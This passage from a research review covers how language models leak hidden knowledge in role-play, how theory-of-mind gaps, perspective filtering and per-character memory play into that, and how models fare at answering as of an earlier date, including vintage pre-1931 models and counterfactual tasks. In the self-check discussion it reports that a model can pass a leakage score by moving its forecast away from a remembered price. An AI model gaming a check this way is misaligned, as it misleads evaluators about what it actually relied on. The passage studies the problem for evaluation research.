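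For Gemma-4-31B, changing the state layout alone raised net use from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 points on 96 new scenes. For Qwen3.8-27B, changing the character description caused most of the increase, and it also raised net use on the new scenes, from 6 to 72 points. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point even with all four parts changed.

None of these changes let the character hear more. A developer who tested Gemma-4-31B only with the Study 2 prompts would have concluded that its characters don't use facts that only the model can see, but rearranging a data file might then have changed that behaviour.

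### Does the model write as an author?

Zhang suggests that models leak because of their training text. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe what a character failed to notice, so a model may continue a scene as an all-knowing author would. Study 3 tested this by asking the open-weight models to write the character's line as the scene's author instead of speaking as the character. Net use was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, both 6 points lower than in role-play.

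This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Both prompts contain the secret and a question asking for it, so a model that simply answers questions from whatever text is in the prompt would produce similar numbers. Zhang did not examine the models' internal activations, though doing so might have helped tell the two explanations apart.

Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, but also lowered permitted use by 9 points. Turning on the models' reasoning made little difference in most cases. Across seven models, net use of foreign speech barely changed, and net use of unheard speech fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse with foreign speech, rising from 63 to 89. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping in a language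 the character didn't understand, then revealed in its reply where the wallet was.

### Stating a belief and applying it

Models show the same gap outside role-play. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want or believe. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and whether paying would be reasonable.

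GPT-5, a 2025 model and the newest tested, scored 98.5% on awareness, 64.4% on behaviour and 40.0% on judgement. GPT-4o scored 95.6%, 49.5% and 15.3%. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o scored far below that on judgement because it usually called Mary's purchase unreasonable, as if she knew about the mould. The wording may partly explain this, since a model could think the question is whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea. Models also did badly on the behaviour question, which doesn't have that ambiguity.

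Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness helped a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement, though GPT-4o reached only 42.2% on judgement even with the reminder. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had almost no effect. The result was similar in CHARM's follow-up, where GPT-4o complied far more often after answering the awareness question.

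Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked whether the models lack the ability or fail to use it. On the SimpleToM stories, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness and 28.9% on behaviour, and a reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. The model could evidently do better than its first score suggested, although the reminder also made the task easier by identifying which fact about Mary matters. Showing the model a solved question from a similar story raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

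The two teams also report different baseline scores for Llama-3.1-8B. On the same stories, Gu and colleagues report 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement. The discrepancy is probably due to differences in prompting or scoring. It is large enough that the model seems to be guessing about judgement in Gu and colleagues' results but is consistently wrong in the other team's.

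More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tasks than comparable models without built-in reasoning, and that OpenAI's o3 did worse when made to reason for longer. This doesn't hold for every model and task, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 did improve in the curse-of-knowledge experiment.

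### Filtering the scene

Before the model answers a question, perspective filtering reduces the scene to what one character knows. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) did this with two prompts. In the first, the model identified the events the character knew about, and in the second, it answered the question using only those events. On one set of stories in which a character misses a change, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 81%. Combining both steps in a single prompt lowered it to 59%. When people wrote the summaries of what the character knew, accuracy reached 96%, so most of the remaining errors came from the model's filtering.

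Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Perceptions to Beliefs* that models were fairly good at labelling who had perceived each part of a story, but still struggled with questions about false beliefs even when given correct labels. To address this, they had the model do the labelling and a simple program delete everything the character had missed.

Zhang tried three kinds of filter. In one, the "list-first" prompt, the model lists what the character can perceive and understand, then answers from the list. In Study 1, this cut net use by 64.7% on average and permitted use by only 2 points. It works if the list leaves out the hidden facts, but GLM-4.7-Flash included them in 91% of its lists for foreign speech.

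In self-filtering, the model itself reduces the scene to the character's perspective. In the third method, the "character view", software does this using the game's records. It keeps every event the character can access and replaces the others with whatever the character can still observe of them, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Mira Sen's list of observations is empty. Given that list, Qwen3.5-9B had her say that she hadn't received the latest findings.

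The table compares these methods on six models and 48 scenes from Study 2. Each cell gives net use in points, then permitted use.

| Input | Unheard speech | Foreign speech | Hidden action | Private message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scene | 57.2 / 89.7% | 31.0 / 91.5% | 45.7 / 79.3% | 56.8 / 94.2% |
| Full scene with a flag and a written rule | 34.4 / 93.4% | 32.3 / 95.6% | 27.2 / 96.6% | 31.3 / 96.8% |
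| Self-filtering | 47.7 / 93.5% | 2.0 / 62.9% | 22.2 / 81.5% | 4.8 / 53.0% |
| Character view | 0.1 / 89.0% | −0.1 / 87.8% | −0.1 / 80.5% | 0.0 / 90.9% |

Self-filtering stopped most leaks of foreign speech and private messages, but it removed a lot of information the character was allowed to know. For example, Qwen3.8-27B reduced a Japanese sentence to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character spoke Japanese.

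The zeros for the character view are expected, because a model can't repeat a sentence it never received. Characters still passed on nearly everything they were allowed to, which is the more useful result. Deleting the hidden event altogether also stopped the leaks, but characters then mentioned the observable part of the event in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% under the character view. The method depends on accurate records of who can perceive what, which games usually have but novels don't.

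*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) uses the same approach for a game of werewolves and villagers. Before each decision, a program assembles the player's input from the public history, that player's private history, the visible status of the players and the legal actions. Only werewolves receive the names of their teammates.

Giving each character a separate input can make a simulation look worse, because the characters can no longer use each other's private information. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared conversations written by one model that saw both characters' private goals with conversations between two models that each saw only their own character's. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, both now old, achieved the characters' goals more often when one model wrote both sides, and human raters found those conversations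 more natural. In bargaining scenes, the single model always brought the two sides to a deal, while characters played by separate models tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely.

### A separate memory for each character

For a novel, someone first has to work out what each character knows. *DREAM* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn the book into a graph of a character's experiences, with a time attached to each event. During role-play, the system finds the events most similar to the current situation, treats the latest of their times as the present, and retrieves only earlier memories. This should prevent many spoilers, but it depends on a good match. If a question about the future resembles a later event, the cut-off could move forward to that event.

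Tang and colleagues use labelled facts from eight novels and also limit which facts each character can know. A character may know a fact because they took part in the event, observed it, belong to an organisation that shares it, or live in a world where everyone knows it. Inspector Lestrade, for example, can't confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made at Baker Street, because Lestrade wasn't there. Each character also has first-person summaries of the scenes they were present for.

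In one test of the labels, every character could search the whole of the same store of facts. Correct refusals fell from 81.2% to 49.8%. With random labels, the system still refused 77.2% of forbidden questions, but its recall of permitted facts fell from 68.1% to 30.5%. The labels therefore have to be accurate, since a system can refuse often just by withholding facts at random.

Even with the correct labels, the system answered nearly a fifth of the questions it should have refused. The novels include *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*, which were very likely in the training data of the underlying model, GPT-5 mini, and filtering the prompt can't remove what the model learned in training.

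## Answering from an earlier date

A researcher can also place a model in the past without giving it a character to play. The prompt tells the model to answer as if it had learned nothing after a given date. If this worked, an economist could have a model make a forecast as if it were 2005 and compare the forecast with what happened. But the model has already read about what happened. Temporal leakage occurs when knowledge from after the setting's date gets into an answer, a prompt or a score.

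The alternative is to train a new model only on text from before the chosen year. Researchers call this a vintage model. It should contain no later knowledge to leave out of its answers, but training one costs far more than adding a line to a prompt, and vintage models are so far much less capable than modern chatbots.

### Telling a model to forget

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, gave the task a formal definition. For a question with cutoff date $t_c$, they divide the relevant facts into those that people could verify before the cutoff ($R_{\text{pre}}$) and those that became verifiable only afterwards ($R_{\text{post}}$). A valid answer depends only on $R_{\text{pre}}$. If a reply makes $n$ separate claims $c_1 \ldots c_n$, its leakage is

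$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(c_i \in R_{\text{post}})$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the claim belongs to the later facts and 0 if not. When a question has a single answer, the researchers first ask it without a cutoff and drop it if the model gets it wrong, because a model can't leak what it doesn't know.

One of the four datasets has 304 questions about events nobody could have predicted. For example, one asks when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground off Italy. The cutoff is a week, a month or a year before the event, so the model should decline to answer. (The printed example has a cutoff two weeks after the wreck, presumably by mistake.) The table shows how often three models gave the true date anyway.

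| Model | Prompt | 1 week before | 1 month before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date only | 67.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | Told to use nothing later | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | Checks its own answer | 34.1% | 22.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Date only | 60.3% | 34.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Told to use nothing later | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Checks its own answer | 2.7% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
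| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Date only | 97.4% | 96.6% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Told to use nothing later | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Checks its own answer | 20.0% | 7.1% | 3.8% |

These models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. With the first two prompts, leaks were generally more common when the cutoff was close to the event. Liu and colleagues think models have trouble placing a nearby event before or after the cutoff. The wording may also contribute, because the question is in the past tense and describes the wreck. This contradicts the supposed date, and a contradiction of one week is easier to miss than one of a year.

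In a second dataset, the model predicts the share price of one of seven large technology companies a year ahead. A prediction within 3% of the real price counts as a leak. GPT-4o leaked in 86.6% of cases when the prompt gave only the date, and in 7.2% when it also included an instruction not to use later information. If forecasts made without later information typically missed by 40%, about 6% of them would still land within 3% by luck, so the 7.2% may include few real leaks.

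The same instruction raised GPT-4o's average distance from human analysts' forecasts from $72 to $491. Part of this increase may have occurred because the model followed the instruction. Amazon and Alphabet each split their shares 20-for-1 in mid-2022, and many of the cutoffs fall before that. A model that really answered from late 2021 would give prices for these two companies that are about twenty times too high.

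One version of the self-check includes a hint to consider the actual later price when the model decides whether later knowledge has leaked into its forecast. A model can then pass by moving its forecast away from the price it remembers, which still uses later knowledge. The score only checks what the answer matches, so it can miss this kind of dependence, which is what the formal definition concerns.

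The other two datasets require several claims per answer. When models listed facts about a Wikipedia topic as of a given date, between 10% and 23% of the results leaked, whatever the prompt. When they listed notable computer science papers from the first part of a year, GPT-4o leaked at least 80% of the time with every prompt. This task is hard because the model has to know the month each paper appeared. Liu and colleagues suggest that training text gives little emphasis to such dates.

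### Knowledge that the question doesn't mention

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether a prompt can also suppress the indirect effects of later events. They told a model that its knowledge ends in 2018 and asked it which year the Tokyo Olympics take place. The right answer is 2020, the scheduled year. A model that answers 2021 has used its knowledge of the pandemic, although the question doesn't mention it. This question is a better test than one about an unpredictable event, because it has a definite answer that someone in 2018 would have given.

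Gao and colleagues wrote 689 of these indirect questions, along with 675 about plain facts and 303 about words whose meaning has changed, such as "TikTok", which in 2010 meant the sound of a clock. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o succeeded on about 82.5% of the facts and 70.0% of the words, but only 19.2% of the indirect questions. The figure for words is less impressive than it looks, because a definition passed if the instruction moved it even slightly closer to the old meaning relative to the new one. Random changes in wording would pass about half the time.

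Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did far better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3% with one version of the prompt and OpenAI's o3 on 47.8%, against 14.4% for GPT-4o. However, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that adding "Let's think step by step" to GPT-4o's prompt cut its rate of correct answers on such questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that reasoning step by step brings up the later events. Models trained to reason may be better at identifying these events and leaving them out of the answer.

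Asai and colleagues had more success by having the model first state its own cutoff in a sentence, then briefly recall relevant facts with their years. Together these steps raised GPT-4o's rate on the indirect questions to 66.4%. A similar gain came from asking GPT-4o whether Shakespeare knows Beth Harmon before asking who taught her chess.

They also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether 900 events from the 13th century onwards had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The reminders raised the average success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. But the right answer to every scored question was "no", so the test, like CHARM, rewards a model that denies everything.

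The success rates are hard to compare across studies. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14.4% of the indirect questions in the first study and 56.7% in the second. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain some of the difference.

### A quiz book from 1940

In *If I Could Turn Back Time*, Bungum, Huang and Kashar (2025) tested models on *Vet De Det*, a Norwegian quiz book published in 1940, whose questions already had answers. They scanned its 1,000 questions and told models to use only knowledge from before 1940, a task they call temporal reframing. One question is which country is larger than the United States and Canada together. The answer in 1940 was the Soviet Union, but no country is that large today.

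The largest model, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, scored 85.0% when the instructions were in English and 82.7% when they were in Norwegian. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 1.6%. An LLM judge compared each reply with the book's answer and was sometimes too strict. For example, it rejected 123 million, the 1930 census count, as the population of the United States because the book gave 130 million. Bungum and colleagues found nine such debatable rejections for the best model. Reversing them would add about one point to its score.

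Many of the questions don't test reframing because their answers haven't changed since 1940. Hedgehogs still eat the same things, so a model that ignored the date would get that question right. A separate score for the questions whose answers have changed would be more informative than the 85.0%. In one error, DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the most famous German writers at the start of the last century and named Rilke and George, who wrote around 1900. In 1940, "the last century" meant the 19th, so the answer should have been Goethe and Schiller. Other failures came from words whose common meaning has shifted, so models can misread a question from 1940 as well as answer it from the wrong date.

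### Does the model know what came first?

A model can follow an instruction to use nothing from after 2016 only if it can tell what came after 2016. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested this ability with events whose years the model had already given correctly. GPT-4.1 always put two 20th-century events in the right order. It ordered lists of five events perfectly in 45% of trials, lists of ten in 10%, and lists of twenty in none. Most errors were small, and the overall order stayed close to the true one.

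Extra reasoning solved the problem. GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort put US presidents in perfect order at every list length up to 43, as did Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also asked for the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia, in order. This task is closer to what a date cutoff requires, because the model had to select names before sorting them. GPT-4.1 never selected the right set in 100 attempts, while GPT-5 at medium effort did so every time. Claude's correct selections rose from 2 to 98 with extended thinking.

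Spotting anachronisms was easier. When a statement paired a president with an event, the models had to label it possible or impossible, and their accuracy stayed above 90%. Accuracy fell when a statement depended on whether several people's lives had overlapped.

A reasoning model's leaks are therefore unlikely to come from confusion about dates it knows. However, the prompts in these tests listed everything the model had to sort, whereas a model making a forecast gets no list of the memories that might influence the result.

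### Look-ahead bias in forecasts

In economics and finance, look-ahead bias is the use of later information in a test on past data. Investors judge a trading method by a backtest, in which they run it on past prices and see how much it would have earned. A backtest of a language model may have this bias because the model may have memorized the prices.

In one example, Kimi-K2 was given US economic statistics for May 2005 and asked to forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year ahead, without using any other knowledge from after May 2002. It argued carefully from the experience of the 1990s and forecast 5.0%. The Fed raised its rate to exactly 5% in May 2006. The argument reads as honest reasoning, but nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model worked out the figure or remembered it.

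Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, the source of this example, found a way to check. They gave the model the same statistics again but said the year was 2030. If the model relies only on the statistics and general economics, its forecasts should not depend on the date. For each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, they collected 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the fake one, then measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

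$$K = \max_x \left| F_{\text{real}}(x) - F_{\text{fake}}(x) \right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of forecasts at or below $x$. None of the three open-weight models (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) passed. This test is closer to the formal definition of leakage than ExAnte's scores are, because it measures whether the answer depends on something it shouldn't.

A model might also fail because it expects the economy of 2030 to work differently, or because it is confused by a prompt that sets the date in 2005 and the end of its knowledge in 2002. Eliseev and Seleznev checked the first possibility by varying the fake date up to 2035, and the forecasts usually changed much less than they did between real and fake dates. They checked the second by making the two dates in the prompt the same, and the models still failed. A pass wouldn't prove much either, since the same later knowledge could influence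 both sets of forecasts.

Look-ahead bias inflates profits more in some setups than in others. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, used a prompt to bring out a model's memories of the market, then reduced their influence on its output. Among five small models, the largest average fall in backtest returns was 67.1%. Returns in 2025, after the remembered period, barely changed for the three larger ones. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, a 2026 review, objects that the method adjusts its strength using inputs from after the cutoff.

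*DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained on text up to different years and reports a smaller effect. When a model had been trained on no text from the year it was trading in, its portfolio earned 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A later model from the same family, which had been trained on that text, earned 33.0, so most of the apparent skill remained without access to it. This method doesn't depend on a model obeying an instruction, but it requires a new model for every year.

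### Writing like 1914

Later knowledge can also show in a writer's style and attitudes. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, had models continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. People are bad at dating short texts, so the researchers trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to estimate the year in which a passage was published. They then compared the estimated dates of real and generated passages using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

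$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\Vert\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions of dates, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far each is from their average $M$. The result is 0 if $P$ and $Q$ are identical.

GPT-4o had the date of the text and a sample passage to imitate, but its divergence from the real prose was still 0.310. With twenty samples, the divergence rose slightly to 0.350. The dating model's estimates of when GPT-4o's text was written varied widely but peaked in the 21st century. Continuing a passage about early cinema, GPT-4o wrote that cold light "has revolutionized the approach to capturing images", a phrase more typical of a modern brochure.

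Fine-tuning worked much better by this measure. After training on about two thousand passages and their real continuations, GPT-4o-mini had a divergence of 0.002, compared with 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. The lower divergence doesn't show that the fine-tuned model was more authentic, because the dating model probably relies on coarse features of style and could easily miss an idea that nobody had in 1914.

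Human readers were harder to fool. Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as beriberi, which doctors often blamed on a fungus. They wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on most of the pairs, keeping the rest for testing. Three experts then judged whether replies were plausible for 1914. They accepted 48% of replies from the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned model. The experts found this difficult and agreed only moderately with one another. They had to decide, for example, how ethnocentric a text must be to be plausible for 1914.

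In a clearer test, new experts saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the real one.

| Source of the answer | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 45 | 30% |
| Real text from 1905–1914 | 83 | 56% |

If the experts couldn't tell the texts apart, they would pick each source about 25% of the time. They mistook the fine-tuned model's text for the real one fairly often, but still picked the real text far more often. GPT-1914 wasn't included, so the result shows that fine-tuning falls short, but not that a vintage model would do better. GPT-1914's continuations sound right but make little sense. Its passage on photography, for instance, includes a warning that an image will turn out too dark if the temperature falls below 20°C.

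### Training only on old text

The largest vintage model with a published description is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States.

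All of this text began on paper, so computers had to transcribe it from scans. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems that use language models make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which the training text is meant to exclude.

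To see what the old text changes, Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin scored higher on standard tests. About half the gap disappeared when they removed questions that would make no sense in 1930, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Poor transcriptions of the old text and a different mix of subjects probably explain much of the rest. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection includes the twin, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

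They then measured how surprising talkie finds later history, using nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. The measure is bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_i \log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

$B$ is the length of the description in bytes, and each $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. An increase of 0.1 on a 100-byte description makes the whole description about a thousand times less probable. Surprise rose after 1930, most clearly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

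Turning talkie into a chatbot brought modern influence back in. Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies and trained it towards the ones the judge preferred, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier, smaller version picked up the modern habit of writing in listicles from this process.

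### How later knowledge gets into old text

The released talkie knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues had used an automatic filter to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Later text typically gets in through wrong dates in library catalogues and modern introductions to old books. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Introducing talkie*, hoped that the team would release the training text, which would let outsiders look for such leaks.

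*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. The model had nevertheless learned about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced both leaks to series of volumes that the catalogue dated by the year the series began.

They also asked five vintage models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. A reply passed the relaxed standard if it gave correct information beyond the description in the question, and the strict standard if it also gave the right year.

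| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Events before cutoff recalled (strict / relaxed) | Events after cutoff recalled (strict / relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
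| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.0% / 0.1% |

The last column can't rule out leaks, because a model that recalls almost nothing from before its cutoff would also recall almost nothing from after it, even if its training text were full of leaks. Measured recall also depends on how the model is asked. Before its chat training, talkie passed the strict standard on only 2.9% of earlier events, so the test missed most of what it could recall.

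Surprise scores can also miss leaks. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on classical Chinese books from before 1840. In the first attempt, Liu dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the 6th century. When Liu gave the model from that attempt the names of the Qing emperors' reigns up to 1840, it began to write the name of the next one.

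Liu re-dated the books and trained a new model. Relative to events up to 1820, events after 1840 were 38% more surprising to this model than to a modern one. However, a search of the cleaned books found at least four written after 1840, which none of the tests on the model had revealed. The surprise also began to rise before 1840, because the court chronicles that supplied much of the text end in 1820. A vintage model's real cutoff can therefore be earlier than its official one on some subjects and later on others.

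Other projects vary the period or the language. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models trained on text from before 1918. It also describes Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

### What each method can test

Testing whether a model can withhold later knowledge requires a model that has that knowledge. The right method is therefore to instruct a model to answer from an earlier date, which works for any date and with the most capable models available. A vintage model can be tested this way only if the researcher chooses a date before its own cutoff.

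Telling a model to answer from an earlier date is a poor way to test foresight, because it may remember what happened next. A vintage model, trained only on text from before a cutoff date, makes such tests possible. Levine and colleagues mention a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Even a small leak of later text into the training data would spoil that experiment, since one sentence could reveal the answer.

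Leaks about Roosevelt matter less if the task is to write computer programs. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few examples of Python, a programming language from 1991, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a few, always with a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Success on the same problem would mean less for a modern model, which has read many similar programs.

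Failures of vintage models are harder to interpret because these models have less text to learn from, much of it badly transcribed, and most tests are in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The language of the test explained some of TypewriterLM's apparent weakness, but Qwen3-4B remained well ahead.

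### Stand-ins for people of the past

Psychologists can't survey people from past centuries, but in 2024 Varnum, Baumard, Atari and colleagues proposed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that models based on historical text could become tools for behavioural science. Underwood and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind, on whether novels about the "New Woman" changed attitudes to marriage in the early 20th century. Historians can't rerun the century without the novels, but they could train one model with them and another without, then compare what the two models write about marriage.

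That experiment would measure the effect of the novels on a model. Whether we could also learn about readers from it depends on how well the model represents them, and the surviving texts are a poor sample of the population. Most of the world's adults couldn't read in 1900, and few of those who could ever published anything. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections, with a bias towards American publications. The records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, contain the words of servants, shopkeepers and thieves as court reporters took them down, but they make up only 0.07% of the text.

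More text of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Talkie's newspapers add variety, but its corpus is still mostly English, and editors decided what to print. A questionnaire given to such a model would at best show what people who got into print tended to write, which can differ from what they believed. It might also understate disagreement, because Underwood and colleagues cite evidence that modern models underrepresent minority opinions when they simulate survey respondents.

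Researchers could check the answers for some periods against opinion polls. George Gallup began regular polling in the United States in 1935, so researchers could ask the version of Ranke-4B with a 1946 cutoff the same questions that people answered at the time. A good match would give some reason to trust a similar model with a 1913 cutoff, although no such polls exist from that period to check it directly.

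Chat training adds another distortion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped decide which of talkie's replies were good, so a survey of talkie's attitudes may partly measure the preferences of a model from 2026. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by training TypewriterLM on answers made almost entirely of words from passages written before 1913, though modern models still helped to select them. As Underwood and colleagues point out, no authentic conversation exists between a person of 1914 and someone from the 21st century, so any model that can hold one has learned part of how to do so from other material. Researchers could avoid the interview by using the model before its chat training and comparing the probabilities it assigns to two different endings of a letter from the period.

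## Planning when the rules are renamed or changed

The tests described so far mostly limited what a character, or the model itself, was supposed to know. Researchers can also change the rules of a problem and see whether a model can still solve it. In simpler tests, the prompt states the new rules in full, while in harder ones the model has to discover them by experiment. Even when given the rules, a model may make mistakes because it has seen the ordinary version of the problem many times in training.

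### One task in two worlds

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, paired each ordinary task with an altered copy. They chose tasks that models did well and set each one under its usual conditions (the default) and again in a counterfactual setting, where one of those conditions is different. They describe a task as a function

$$f_w : X \to Y$$

that turns an input $x$ into an answer $y$ under the conditions $w$ of some world. Ordinary tests vary $x$ and leave $w$ alone. Wu and colleagues changed $w$. A model that has learned a general method should do about as well in both worlds, while a model that relies on memorized answers should do worse in the unfamiliar one.

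Addition is the easiest example. In ordinary arithmetic, 46 + 37 = 83. Base 9 has no digit 9, so we carry at nine instead of ten, but the usual school method is otherwise the same. The last digits, 6 and 7, add up to thirteen, which is one nine and four, so we write 4 and carry 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, which makes the answer 84. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 two-digit sums for each base and chose only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 one, so a model that ignored the instruction would score zero.

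A model might also fail because it doesn't understand what base 9 is. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also depends on which rules apply. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 48 is 49 in base 10 but 50 in base 9.

| Base | GPT-4, answering directly | GPT-4, step by step | Comprehension check |
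|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |

These scores are for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and don't show how well current models would do. GPT-4 could evidently count in base 9, but it got most of the sums wrong. When it answered directly, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rare but closer to base 10. This suggests that its familiarity with a base mattered more than how similar the base was to base 10.

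The other ten tasks ranged from logic to guitar chords and showed the same pattern. One used ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of test programs in Python but only 24.8% in ThonPy, although it scored 90.9% on the comprehension check. In the chess task, it judged whether an opening was legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

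GPT-4 did more than recite, since it scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, and 16 worked examples in the prompt raised its base-9 score from 38.6% to 88.4%. Its results on longer sums reflected both recall and reasoning. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. Wu and colleagues conclude that recall and reasoning coexist on a continuum.

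The comparison assumes that the two versions are equally hard, which is difficult to guarantee. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and a person who grew up with base 10 would also slow down and make mistakes. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people would manage the altered tasks if they had enough time.

### Blocksworld in two vocabularies

Researchers who test planning usually change the names in a problem but keep its rules the same. Their standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks into specified stacks. The hand can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

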